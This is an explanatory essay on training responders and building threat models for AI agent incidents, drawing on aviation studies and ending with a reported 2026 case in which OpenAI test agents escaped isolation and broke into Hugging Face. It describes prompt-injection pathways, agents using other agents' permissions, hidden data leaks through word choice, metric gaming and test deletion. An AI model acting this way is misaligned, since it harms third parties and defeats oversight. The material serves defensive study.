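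*Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events* (Hancock, Cruit and colleagues, 2022), a review for the US Federal Aviation Administration, argues that pilots will increasingly need this kind of flexibility. Checklists tell a pilot what to do if a certain fault appears, but a highly automated aircraft can get into more states than anyone can write checklists for. As automation prevents the common failures, those that remain will be rarer and less like one another. AI agents have a worse form of the same problem, since their developers can't list everything they might do. But the argument shows only that flexible problem-solving would be useful. The 2018 experiment left to future research whether anyone can teach a general version of it that works in entirely new situations.

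### A procedure for the moment of surprise

If trainers can't teach the right answer in advance, perhaps they can teach people how to look for it. Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues (2020), in *The Effectiveness of a Mnemonic-Type Startle and Surprise Management Procedure for Pilots*, tested a procedure with four steps and the mnemonic COOL:

1. Calm down: take a deep breath, sit upright and relax the shoulders and hands.
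2. Observe: read out the basic instruments and describe what the aircraft is doing, before trying to explain it.
3. Outline: say what makes sense and what doesn't, and form a diagnosis.
4. Lead: state a plan and carry it out.

Twelve airline pilots learned the procedure in a ten-minute briefing and practised it in the simulator. Another twelve flew the same practice scenarios without the procedure. All 24 then flew four scenarios: a wing flap that failed to extend, cargo that broke loose and slid towards the tail, a false stall alarm after a bird strike, and a faulty airspeed indicator. The researchers scored each pilot against a list of good responses.

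| | Pilots taught COOL | Other pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate actions to keep the aircraft under control | 55% | 78% |
| Correct diagnosis of the problem | 50% | 50% |
| Later decisions that made the flight safer | 60% | 34% |

The procedure improved later decisions but seems to have worsened the first few seconds of the response. The researchers had told the pilots that controlling the aircraft always came first. When the cargo slid back and the nose pitched up sharply, five of the eight COOL pilots with usable recordings still began reading out instruments before they had recovered. They may have been trying too hard to use the procedure because they knew the researchers were testing it.

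The most useful finding for unfamiliar risks is that the COOL pilots made better decisions even though they were no better at diagnosing the problem. None of the 24 pilots worked out that the cargo had moved, but five of eleven COOL pilots left more room for error by flying the rest of that circuit at a safer height, compared with one of eleven in the other group.

To counter poor reactions in the first seconds, a procedure should start with the urgent action. A Flight Safety Foundation article describes callouts that follow this order: bring the nose to the horizon, set power to 80% and level the wings, and only then analyse the problem and decide what to do.

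Part of the COOL procedure deals with startle, the body's fast reaction to something sudden or threatening, such as a bang. Surprise, by contrast, is the discovery that events don't match expectations. Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effects of the two in *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*. Twenty-six pilots flew eight scenarios while numbers played through their headsets, and pressed a button once for odd numbers and twice for even ones. Slow answers suggested that an event was taking up their attention.

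The more an event startled pilots, the more slowly they answered, by about 49 milliseconds for each point on a five-point scale. Surprise had no clear effect once the researchers accounted for startle and differences between scenarios. At the same level of startle, pilots took 257 milliseconds longer to answer during the engine failure than during an uneventful take-off, so struggling to control the aircraft probably mattered much more than being startled. More experienced pilots lost less time, but they were also older, so the difference could be due to age, experience or both.

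This study did not test any training, and it does not show that surprise is harmless. Chen and colleagues measured answers only during the 28 seconds after each event. Pilots in the 2018 experiment needed about two minutes to identify a bad airspeed indicator, so much of the reframing could happen after the measurement period ended. AI incident responders usually get an alert on a screen rather than a bang and a violent lurch. They will probably suffer less from startle than pilots do, and more from holding on to a wrong explanation for an hour.

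### What airlines changed

Aviation had started to change its training before most of these studies appeared. In 2013 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets standards for air travel, published a manual on evidence-based training. ICAO gave two reasons for the change. The first is that regulators had built the existing programmes largely around accidents in early jets, believing that repeating an event in training was enough to reduce the risk. Each new kind of accident led to another item, until the programmes were full and training had become a box-ticking exercise. The second is that nobody can foresee every plausible accident, and in a system as complex and reliable as modern aviation, the next one may be completely unexpected.

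The manual therefore replaces much of the fixed list with eight competencies. Several are about flying, such as controlling the aircraft by hand and applying procedures, while others are general, including communication, workload management, situation awareness, and problem-solving and decision-making. In a typical session, instructors first observe the crew on a realistic flight to find its weaknesses, then have the pilots practise a few manoeuvres that depend on physical skill, and spend the remaining time on scenarios that develop the competencies. A session can still include an engine failure, but the instructor uses it to see how the crew divides the work and makes decisions.

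This system still uses past events. Airlines choose the scenarios using accident reports, flight recordings, observations of ordinary flights and training results, which are the "evidence" in the name. But they no longer assume that rehearsing the last accident is enough to protect against future ones.

No published comparison appears to show that airlines with evidence-based training have fewer accidents, and it would be very hard to produce one. *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity on pilot trainees’ performance and stress responses* (2025) puts the recent rate at 0.14 fatal accidents per million flights. To detect a halving of that rate with reasonable confidence, researchers would need data on about 45 fatal accidents among crews with the older training. Collecting that data would take more than 300 million flights, or several years of worldwide airline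 traffic.

Researchers have to settle for measures closer to the training itself. *Startle Effect Management*, a study by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) for Europe's aviation safety agency, put 40 KLM pilots through a classroom lesson and a simulator session on managing startle. Afterwards the pilots were better at collecting information following an unexpected event. The two parts together worked better than the classroom lesson alone, though NLR concluded that pilots would need more repetition for the effects to last. The study doesn't show that the pilots made better decisions, because their task was to carry out the technique properly, as Landman and colleagues point out in their 2020 paper.

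NLR also reports that European rules now require airlines to cover startle and surprise in several kinds of pilot training. So regulators acted on a sensible argument and a few small experiments, without proof that the new training prevents crashes. That seems reasonable when the old method has a known flaw and the new one uses the same simulator hours. AI companies are in a similar position, but most of them don't have a simulator or hours set aside for training.

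### Tabletop exercises and role-play games

People who prepare for AI emergencies mostly use tabletop exercises, in which participants discuss how they would respond to an unfolding scenario. In 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ran two on AI security incidents with government agencies and companies, and used what it learned to write a guide to sharing information during such an incident.

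*Intelligence Rising* is a role-play game about the development of advanced AI. Teams play governments and leading AI companies over several rounds spanning years. In each round they decide which research to fund, how much to spend on safety, what to keep secret and whom to make agreements with. The facilitators then work out the consequences and may introduce a crisis. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the facilitators' experience of 43 games. They often saw races between teams make the world less stable, and they saw teams reach international agreements that later came under strain.

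RAND, an American research organisation, has run "Day After" exercises since the 1990s, first on nuclear weapons and attacks on computer networks. Players deal with a crisis set in the future, then with a worse stage of it, and then return to the present to discuss what the government could do now to prepare better. RAND has adapted the method to advanced AI, with players acting as the US president's senior security advisers. In its Robot Insurgency scenario, they must respond to damaging cyberattacks while still unsure who or what is behind them.

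These exercises can expose practical gaps, such as two agencies each expecting the other to call the company. They also let people experience pressures that a report can only describe. A player who signs a safety agreement and then breaks it because a rival seems to be cheating will probably remember why such agreements are fragile. But the players are responding to rules the designers wrote, so the games are weak evidence of what real governments would do.

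Neither *Intelligence Rising* nor RAND seems to have published a test of whether players handle a later, different crisis better than people who never played. Emergency medicine has a longer record with such exercises. *What is the value of health emergency preparedness exercises?* (Skryabina et al., 2017) reviewed the research and found that participants generally gained knowledge and confidence. Most of the studies relied on participants' self-reports, and very few followed participants into a real emergency.

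The evidence is better for debriefs, the discussions that follow a good exercise. Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli's *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (2013) combined results from 46 groups of participants and found that debriefs improved performance by about 25% on average. Most of the later tasks were similar to the ones debriefed, so the result doesn't settle whether debriefs help with unfamiliar tasks.

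The pilot studies point to two weaknesses in the usual tabletop exercise. First, a facilitator who opens with "an attacker has taken over one of your agents" tells the players what kind of incident they are facing, as the predictable drills did. Second, the players only describe what they would do, so a responder can say "we'd cancel its access" without discovering that 40,000 copies of the agent share the same password, or that nobody in the room has the authority to cancel it.

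### A training block for AI incident responders

Nobody has yet shown that varied, unannounced practice helps people respond to AI incidents. Applying the cockpit results to AI work is an inference, and it could fail for two reasons. The physics of flight doesn't change between drills, whereas a company may replace its agents twice in a year, and some of what responders learned will then be wrong. Unlike an engine, an agent might also react to what responders plan, for example by working around a block. But in both jobs people have to recognise a problem before they can apply what they know about it, and this seems to be what mattered in the experiments.

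A company could try training the responders who look after its AI agents in two three-hour sessions, using a copy of its systems filled with invented customer data. Each responder works through twelve 20-minute drills, with a ten-minute debrief after each. Nine of the drills contain an incident, and together they teach three principles.

| Principle | First drill | Second drill | Third drill |
|---|---|---|---|
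| Text that an agent reads can act as an order | Hidden text on a web page makes an agent mail out a customer file | A supplier's invoice makes an agent change a bank account number | A comment in a program makes an agent delete a backup |
| An agent can act through another agent's permissions | An agent with no file access leaves a request in a shared notebook | An agent files a support ticket that a more powerful agent carries out | An agent edits a template that the payments agent uses |
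| Stopping one agent may leave its work running | A second copy has its own password | A task scheduled for midnight still runs | Another company's system has already accepted the request |

The remaining three drills are false alarms, such as a large but legitimate backup. Without them, responders could learn to score well by shutting everything down at the first odd reading, a habit that would be very expensive for the company in practice.

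The instructor runs the exercises in mixed order and tells responders only that they're on duty. Responders get the alerts, logs and tools they would have at work, and they have to act on the system instead of describing what they'd do. The instructor explains the cause only afterwards. In the debrief, responders say what first misled them, which principle applied, and what change to the system would make that principle stop being useful.

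They also learn a short procedure, which changes the order of COOL because of what happened to the pilots' immediate actions:

1. Limit the harm with a step that is easy to undo, such as holding all outgoing mail from the agents.
2. Read out what the logs show, without naming a cause.
3. Give a best guess at the cause, and name one observation that would prove it wrong.
4. Choose a next step that would still be sensible if the guess is wrong.

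The last step is to take precautions without knowing what is wrong, as the pilots did when they flew higher without ever finding out about the loose cargo. For a responder, this might mean keeping the mail on hold overnight and calling in an outside specialist, even though the most likely explanation is harmless.

### A trial with withheld scenarios

To find out whether the varied block works, the company would need to assign responders at random to either that block or a predictable version with the same hours, tools, principles and procedure. In the predictable version, the instructor announces each problem and its solution, and the responders repeat one drill for each principle until it goes smoothly. Comparing the varied block with no training would show only that six hours of practice is better than none.

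A separate team writes the test scenarios before the teaching starts and keeps them from the instructors, who might otherwise drift towards teaching the answers. Each responder faces two of these scenarios.

The first is a new combination. An agent leaves a request in a shared notebook, a second agent acts on it, and several copies start queuing customer files to send out. The obvious response, cancelling the password that the copies share, would release the files, because the mail filter holding them back uses the same password. The pilots who added power made a similar mistake. Responders have a fair chance of checking what else depends on the password if they have learned that stopping one thing can leave others running, rather than memorised a list of things to switch off.

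The second scenario has a new mechanism, the leak through word choice. Customers complain that outsiders know their private details, and the logs show nothing wrong. The graders should score whether the responder limits the harm, notices that the familiar explanations don't fit, avoids announcing a false cause, and asks for help from outside the team. They shouldn't score the diagnosis, because hardly anyone will find the cause in an hour.

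The graders work from recordings and don't know which training a person had. They score the first few minutes separately from later decisions, since the COOL study found opposite effects on the two. Half the responders in each group take the tests in the week after training and the other half three months later, because the pilot studies don't show how long the benefit lasts.

The trial would have to be bigger than the pilot studies. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of responders who succeed in the two groups, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

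$$n \approx \frac{7.8\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 7.8 reflects the conventional 5% risk of finding a difference when none exists and 80% chance of detecting a real one. If 35% of the predictable group and 60% of the varied group succeeded, the trial would need about 60 people in each group at each testing date, or about 240 in all. With ten per group, as in the 2018 experiment, it would reliably detect only gaps of about 50 percentage points or more. Few companies have 240 incident responders, so several would have to run the trial together. They would also have to test people individually, perhaps with an actor playing the colleague on the phone, because testing teams would require 240 teams.

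The companies should write down their predictions before they see any results. The pilot evidence suggests that the varied group will do better than the other group with the shared password and about equally well with the leak through word choice. If that happens, the companies can describe the course as preparation for new combinations of familiar problems, but they will need other protection against new mechanisms, such as limits on what agents can reach. If the varied group also does clearly better with the leak, that will be some of the first direct evidence that responders can learn a general skill for handling the unfamiliar. Another team should then try to repeat the result with a different new mechanism.

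## How threat models are built and what they leave out

Trainers base incident-response drills on a threat model, so a hazard missing from the model will probably be missing from the drills too. Safety teams also use threat models to decide what to test before a release and which permissions to give an agent.

The gaps are easiest to see in a model of one system. Suppose a software company uses an agent to answer customers' email and fix bugs in the company's code. The agent can read and send mail, open customer files, change the code and install free software packages from the internet. A mail filter stops customer files from being sent as attachments. An engineer must approve each code change before it goes into the product. But the company publishes part of its code, and outsiders can read the agent's changes to that part as soon as the agent saves them.

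### Building a threat model for one agent

The team starts by deciding what the threat model covers. They include the agent, the mailbox, the code and the engineer who approves changes, but leave out the firm that supplies the underlying language model and any agents that customers use to write their emails. Every team has to leave something out, but teams get little help in choosing what. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a review hosted by Oxford University, reports that there is no standard way to list what an AI system depends on, which creates blind spots where one company's product connects to another's. It also reports that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

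The team next lists its assets, the things it wants to protect. Here they include the customer files, the code, the passwords stored in it and the company's ability to send mail that people trust. The list depends on whose losses count. Ziosi and colleagues contrast the international standards ISO 31000, which defines risk by its effect on an organisation's objectives, and ISO/IEC Guide 51, which defines it by the probability and severity of harm to people. A team might list a lost contract under the first definition, and under the second it would also list the customer whose new address reaches a violent former partner.

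The team then lists sources of harm. Outsiders can attack the agent and employees can misuse it, but it can also do damage that nobody intended. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) divides hazards into incompetence, where a system fails at something people want, and competence, where it succeeds at something they don't want. If an engineer tells the agent to make a failing software test pass, an incompetent agent might break another part of the program, while a competent one might delete the test. Wisakanto and colleagues expect competence hazards to cause the larger harms. These hazards are also harder to test for, because most tests check whether a system does what somebody specified.

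A pathway is the series of steps from a source to a harm. Wisakanto and colleagues trace one for an AI system that answers questions from a store of documents. An attacker submits a document containing hidden instructions, and the system, which accepts documents from outside, stores it. Later, a routine question causes the system to retrieve the document, follow the instructions and forward private data to the attacker. Writing out the steps reveals a delay between the attack and the leak, so an investigator who read only the documents submitted on the day of the leak would miss the cause. But Touzet and colleagues found that public scenarios usually leave out part of the chain from hazard to harm, and tend to cover a single field, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons.

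Finally, the team writes down what should stop each pathway and looks for ways the harm could happen anyway.

| Pathway | Safeguard | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider hides an instruction in an email, and the agent mails out a customer file | The mail filter blocks the attachment | The agent can paste the contents into the message itself |
| An outsider publishes a doctored software package, the agent installs it to fix a bug, and the package steals passwords | An engineer approves each code change | The package runs during testing, before the engineer sees the change |
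| The agent misreads a bug report and deletes the record of current orders | The company makes a backup every night | The agent's password also opens the backup |
| A manager tells the agent to reduce the number of open complaints, and it closes them unanswered, including one about a dangerous fault | The manager checks the number every week | The number goes down, as the manager wanted |

To turn this into a risk model, the team would have to assign a probability to each pathway. Even without probabilities, the engineers can act on the last column by putting the backup behind a different password and testing new packages on a machine that holds no passwords.

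### Three ways to look for hazards

If the team had written down whatever came to mind, the table would reflect its members' jobs. Security engineers think of attackers and might have missed the complaints. Several methods make the search for threats more systematic, and they differ mainly in where they start.

One way to build a threat model is to start from past attacks. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques that attackers have used, or researchers have demonstrated, against AI systems. The catalogue groups techniques by the attacker's aim at each stage, such as getting in or taking data out. The team checks whether each technique could work on its agent. It would find the hidden instruction and the doctored package this way.

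A team can also extend an existing entry to cover a new threat. Wisakanto and colleagues start with "phishing" in ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computers, and derive the threat of an AI that writes a tailored fraudulent email to each victim. But these catalogues cover attacks, and there is no attacker when a company's own agent deletes the orders or closes the complaints. A collection of AI accidents might fill part of that gap, but it would have all the limits of the incident record.

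The second method starts from a feared outcome and works backwards. Engineers developed fault trees in the early 1960s to study failures of ballistic missiles, including launches that nobody had ordered. The analyst puts the outcome at the top, asks what could directly cause it, and repeats the question for each cause. Causes that must occur together are joined by AND (∧), and alternatives by OR (∨). For a customer file that reaches an outsider, the team might write

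$$T = I \wedge R \wedge \big[(M \wedge F) \vee P\big]$$

where *I* means that the agent treats an outsider's text as an order, *R* that it can read customer files, *M* that it sends one by mail, *F* that the filter fails, and *P* that it saves one with the published code. Multiplying this out gives two routes to the leak:

$$T = (I \wedge R \wedge M \wedge F) \vee (I \wedge R \wedge P)$$

Engineers call these minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of causes that are enough to produce the outcome. The route through the published code needs only three things to happen, and no safeguard has to fail, because the team protected the mail but forgot to protect the code. Both routes include *R*, so removing the agent's access to customer files would close both.

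The formula is informative, but a fault tree covers only the outcome at the top, so unanswered complaints get no tree unless someone already worries about them. Trees also work best for machines made of separate parts with known ways of failing. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that neural networks don't divide up like this, and that an AI system can find routes to failure that nobody drew. The formula also uses a single term, *I*, for the part of the agent that engineers understand least.

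The third method starts from the system and works forwards. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, analysts treat accidents as failures of control, even when every part works as designed. They first list the losses they want to avoid and the system states that could lead to them. They then diagram who controls what and what information each controller receives. For each control action, they ask whether harm could follow if the controller fails to take it, takes it when it shouldn't, takes it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or too late. Finally, they ask what could cause each of these unsafe actions or omissions.

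The engineer's approval of a code change can go wrong in several ways. An urgent security fix may wait all weekend for approval. An engineer who gets 60 changes a day may approve one without understanding it. The approval may arrive after a doctored package has already run, or it may remain valid after the agent has edited the change again. STPA also leads the team to the problem with the complaints, because the manager steers the agent by a number that falls whether or not customers get help. But the team can analyse only the connections it draws. If the diagram omits the notebook that two agents share, the questions won't cover it.

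Wisakanto and colleagues also work forwards, but from a list of the system's properties, which they call aspects. These fall into four groups: capabilities, knowledge of particular fields, affordances (the access and surroundings that let the system act) and the parts of society it affects. The assessor takes one aspect at a time, imagines it at its highest plausible level while the others stay the same, and asks what harm becomes possible. For example, an agent that was much better at programming could write a tool to get around a missing permission. An agent that could send unlimited mail could send 100,000 false product recalls in the company's name.

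Assessors then consider pairs of aspects. For example, the agent writes public summaries and learns from text that other agents have written. Considering these together might lead someone to ask whether the summaries could carry information that human readers don't notice, which is close to the leak through word choice. None of the other methods here does much to lead the team toward this risk, but even this one depends on someone on the team knowing that text can carry hidden information.

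Twelve aspects can be combined into 66 pairs and 220 groups of three. Wisakanto and colleagues don't expect anyone to work through the larger groups, and suggest covering them with lists of threats that people already know or have imagined. This is a weakness, since one of their own examples of a dangerous combination has three parts: advanced reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a system. They also prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one, so they accept a shallower analysis of each pathway in order to cover more of them.

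The table below is a judgement of what a careful team would probably find on this agent, not the results of a trial.

| Hazard | Catalogue of attacks | Fault tree for a leaked file | STPA | Aspects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction hidden in an email | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Doctored package that steals passwords | Yes | No | Perhaps | Yes |
| Orders deleted by mistake | No | No | Yes | Yes |
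| Complaints closed unanswered | No | No | Yes | Perhaps |
| Customer details hidden in word choice | No | No | No | Perhaps |

The fault tree does badly partly because the team drew only one, and a tree for stolen passwords would have found the doctored package. The aspect method may look better than it is, because its result of "perhaps" depends heavily on who uses it. No independent trial appears to have tested whether it helps teams find more hazards in AI systems. Ziosi and colleagues cite it as a systematic method in their review, but Wisakanto and one of her co-authors helped write that review.

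A small team can sensibly start with the catalogue, because it is quick and attackers reuse what works. The team can then draw a fault tree for each of the worst outcomes it has identified, and use one of the forward methods to look for outcomes it hadn't considered.

### Why a tidy model hides its gaps

The formula for the leaked file leaves out the possibility that the agent attaches the wrong customer's file to a reply by mistake, without any outsider instructing it. Checking the algebra won't reveal this omission, because the algebra is correct for the causes the team listed.

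Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested how well people notice this kind of omission, using a tree for a car that won't start. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the main results. The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". People estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

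The 93 people who saw the full tree gave "all other problems" 7.8%. Another 29 people saw a tree without the starting system, ignition and mischief branches, which the first group had given a total of 39%. The second group should therefore have given "all other problems" about 46.8%, but it gave 14%. Most of the difference went to the remaining branches, and the battery's share was 43%, compared with 26% in the first group. A third group, of 26 people, saw a tree without the battery, fuel and engine branches. It should have given "all other problems" 61.1%, but it gave 22.7%.

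These people had fair warning. The instructions stated that the named categories probably didn't cover every possibility.

Expertise helped somewhat. The researchers repeated the test with 29 car mechanics who had about 15 years of experience on average. Those who saw the tree without the starting system, ignition and mischief branches should have given "all other problems" 44.1%, but they gave it 21.5%. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as everyone else. That is a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "all other problems", while students who saw the same tree moved 16%. Still, the sample was small, and the mechanics overlooked more than half of what had been removed.

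In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely to fail to start. This result is more worrying for anyone who approves an AI system based on a threat model, because an incomplete model may lead them to underestimate the total danger as well as overrate the listed dangers relative to the missing ones.

The main explanation is what psychologists call availability. People judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and a diagram brings its own branches to mind. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees?*, tested this against two other explanations, ambiguity and credibility. Under ambiguity, readers may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to and file it under one that is still on the diagram. Under credibility, they may trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important. Russo and Kolzow concluded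 that availability is a broad threat to such estimates and that ambiguity can make the problem worse.

The size of the effect is less certain than the percentages suggest, because the 46.8% comes from the answers of people who saw the full tree, and nobody checked it against repair records. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that splitting one branch into two made it seem more important. The full tree may therefore have led people to overestimate the causes it named, which could explain some of the gap. Either way, people's estimates depended heavily on which branches someone else had chosen to include. Readers of an AI threat model probably depend even more on what it includes, because people have far less experience of AI agents going wrong than of cars that won't start.

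Slovic and colleagues also list the kinds of pathway experts tend to overlook, and a team can use the list to check its own model. One is a single cause that disables several safeguards at once. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, one fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their cables ran close together. The backup that opens with the agent's own password has the same flaw. Another is how people react to a safeguard. Levees make floods rarer, but they also encourage people to build on flood plains, so the average yearly damage goes up. An engineer who trusts the mail filter may likewise stop reading what the agent sends. The list comes from past accidents, but it describes analysts' mistakes, which probably change more slowly than the technology.

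Ziosi and colleagues warn that where they list few open problems, people may not understand the area well enough to say what is wrong with it. A branch of a threat model with only one or two entries may be short for the same reason.

### How companies and the EU choose what to track

The largest AI developers publish safety frameworks that list the dangers they will test for and how they will respond. Like the branches of a fault tree, a framework's categories direct the attention of the company's staff and other readers.

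*Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (Maynard, 2026) compares the documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. Its clearest case is persuasion, meaning the use of a model to change what people believe. In December 2023, OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework tracked four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; model autonomy; and persuasion. The company removed persuasion in April 2025 because it had decided that the framework was for harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It would deal with persuasion through its usage policies and misuse investigations, without published thresholds.

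In May 2026 the subject returned as "harmful manipulation" in a separate document that OpenAI wrote to meet new legal requirements in California and the EU. OpenAI called its approach to this category exploratory. Maynard sees little evidence that the danger itself had suddenly grown. In his view, the change was that regulators had begun to influence the list.

Maynard derives four filters from such cases that a risk has to pass before a company will choose to track it: whether the company can measure it, whether it is severe enough, whether anyone can audit it, and how much acting on it would disadvantage the company against competitors. He calls the risks that fail "orphan risks". The closed complaints would probably fail all four filters. No standard test for them exists, and each one does little damage. Outsiders can't easily check them, and a company that made its agent slower and more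 careful could lose business.

Each filter can be defended. A framework that covered every possible harm would spread the staff too thin, and a threshold for something nobody can measure can't be enforced. OpenAI could also argue that people still worked on persuasion under different rules. But only the severity filter concerns how dangerous a risk is, so a framework that applies all the filters together can exclude a severe risk for failing any of the other three. New kinds of risk will tend to fail on measurement because nobody has yet established tests for them.

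Maynard's evidence shows what the companies wrote and when, but it is weaker evidence of why. He also based the paper on a draft he produced with Fable 5, a model made by Anthropic, one of the four companies he compares. He discloses this and says he spent three days rewriting the draft himself. The pattern he describes has at least one exception, since Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025.

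Ziosi and colleagues raise a problem with how AI companies handle even the risks they track. The companies mostly treat a model's ability as a stand-in for risk and set a level of ability at which they will add protections. US aviation rules, by contrast, limit the chance of a fault that prevents safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight hour. Ability is a poor stand-in for harms that don't show up in a model's performance, such as violations of people's basic rights. Many companies also judge a new model by how much risk it adds compared with their previous model or a competitor's. If every model adds a little, each can pass while the total risk keeps rising.

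Separate categories can also hide what happens between them. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, describes a catastrophe that grows out of several harms that make one another worse. They include disinformation, surveillance, cyberattacks and unemployment. If *H* is the amount of harm, his claim about two such factors is that

$$H(A \text{ and } B) \gg H(A) + H(B)$$

For example, people who have lost their jobs might be more likely to believe disinformation, and a government facing unrest might turn to surveillance. A company could test for each of these risks separately, find each one tolerable and never consider how they combine. Bales argues only that a catastrophe from such a combination is plausible enough to study, without estimating its likelihood. His argument is enough to show a gap in the frameworks, but it doesn't establish how much effort should go into closing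 it.

Companies make some provision for risks outside their main lists. OpenAI's April 2025 framework had a second tier of "research categories" for risks such as a model deliberately hiding its abilities during tests. The company studies these risks without the full set of thresholds.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further. Signing is voluntary, but the legal duties behind it are binding, and most major developers have signed. The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also search for other large-scale risks to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. They have to consider what the model can do, how it tends to behave and how people will use it, which resembles the aspect-based method.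 They must then write scenarios for whatever they find.

So the Code has an "all other problems" branch with a duty attached, which improves on a closed list. But the company does the searching and makes the first judgement about what counts. It can hardly leave out harmful manipulation, because the Code names it. If it overlooks an unnamed risk, a regulator has to think of that risk independently before objecting. The fault-tree experiment gives some reason to expect both the company and the regulator to give unnamed risks too little attention.

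### What open-ended red teaming adds

Red teamers attack a system to find its flaws before someone else does. They usually have a target, such as getting an AI agent to reveal a password. In open-ended red teaming, they have access and time but no fixed target, and they report anything that worries them. The EU Code requires some open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour. But it makes this testing part of assessing a risk the company has already identified, so the testers may still start with a category of risk in mind.

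In the invented company, a tester with two free days might ask the agent to fix a bug a customer reported. The agent fixes it. To explain the change, it copies the customer's entire message, including her address and order history, into the note it saves with the published code. Nobody attacked the agent, and every step was part of its job. The team's fault tree included leaks through the published code, but only when an agent was following an outsider's orders. The tester finds this leak by watching what the agent actually does, which no diagram can show.

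A test that finds no problem is much weaker evidence. As Wisakanto and colleagues point out, testers who fail to produce a dangerous behaviour haven't shown that the system is incapable of it, and they often can't tell whether they tried hard enough. More capable models may also notice that they are being tested and behave differently. Two days is too short to reveal harms that build up slowly, such as a habit of closing complaints. A tester reading the agents' summaries would see nothing odd in their wording, so she would miss that leak.

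Open-ended testing therefore seems most useful for finding new combinations of ordinary behaviour. It works better when the testers come from different fields, because a nurse, a fraud investigator and a specialist in secret writing will each find different things odd. Wisakanto and colleagues complain that red-team results often stay separate from a company's other assessments. In this case, somebody should add the leaked note to the fault tree and then check what else the agent copies into places that outsiders can read.

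### When to stop looking

Managers object that a search for unlisted hazards can never be finished. A company that wants to release an agent on Friday needs to know when its team is done, but the team can always think of a reason to search for another week. The search also takes engineers' time away from fixing known problems, such as an insecure backup password.

One reply is to set a time limit in advance, for example a fifth of all testing hours. A second is to define coverage by the system's properties. With twelve properties, the team considers each one and all 66 pairs, then stops. At 20 minutes each, that takes 26 hours. The 220 groups of three would take another 73. A third is to keep a record of assumptions, such as "the agent can't write to the calendar" or "only our engineers can add text to the code". When one of these stops being true, somebody reopens that part of the model.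 Wisakanto and colleagues make this record central to their method, because a safety claim can fail when an assumption behind it does, and nobody will check an assumption that isn't written down.

A team can also borrow a technique that ecologists use to count fish. Two groups search for hazards separately and compare their lists. If one finds *a* hazards, the other finds *b*, and *c* appear on both lists, the estimated total is

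$$N \approx \frac{a \times b}{c}$$

If one group lists 20 hazards, the other lists 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 30 (20 × 15 ÷ 10). The groups have found 25 between them, so about five remain. This assumes that the groups work independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. The second assumption is certainly false. Hazards that are hard for one group to imagine are usually hard for the other too, so five is probably too low. The method is more trustworthy when it shows that many hazards are missing. If the two lists hardly overlap, the team has stopped too early.

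These replies answer the practical objection. Ordinary testing has no natural end either, and companies stop it when the budget runs out without concluding that testing is pointless. But the replies don't establish how much searching is enough, since a time limit mostly reflects what the company is willing to pay. The list of aspects is itself a tree that somebody drew, so it can be incomplete too, and Wisakanto and colleagues expect assessors to add hazards that their own lists lack. The record of assumptions leaves out those people don't realise they are making, which may be the most dangerous.

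A company should therefore not give an agent more access just because an open-ended search found nothing. In this example, the team could remove the agent's access to customer files whenever it works on code, and have it ask a person for any customer details it needs. This would close the route through the published code that the team found with its fault tree. It would also limit what the agent could reveal during coding work through routes that nobody has thought of.

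## How the AI agent incidents of 2026 compared with earlier warnings

OpenAI found some gaps in its threat model in July 2026, when AI agents that it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. People had been warning about misbehaving AI systems for years, so the break-in is an unusually good chance to check which warnings described what happened, and whether OpenAI had acted on them.

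### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 cybersecurity tasks that university researchers published in May 2026. Each task gives an agent software with a known flaw. The agent has to turn the flaw into a working attack and retrieve a hidden code to prove that the attack worked. To measure its models' full capabilities, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. It intended to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another.

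According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, agents reached the internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on Hugging Face's servers, took passwords and some internal data, and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the next day its staff connected the alert to the attack.

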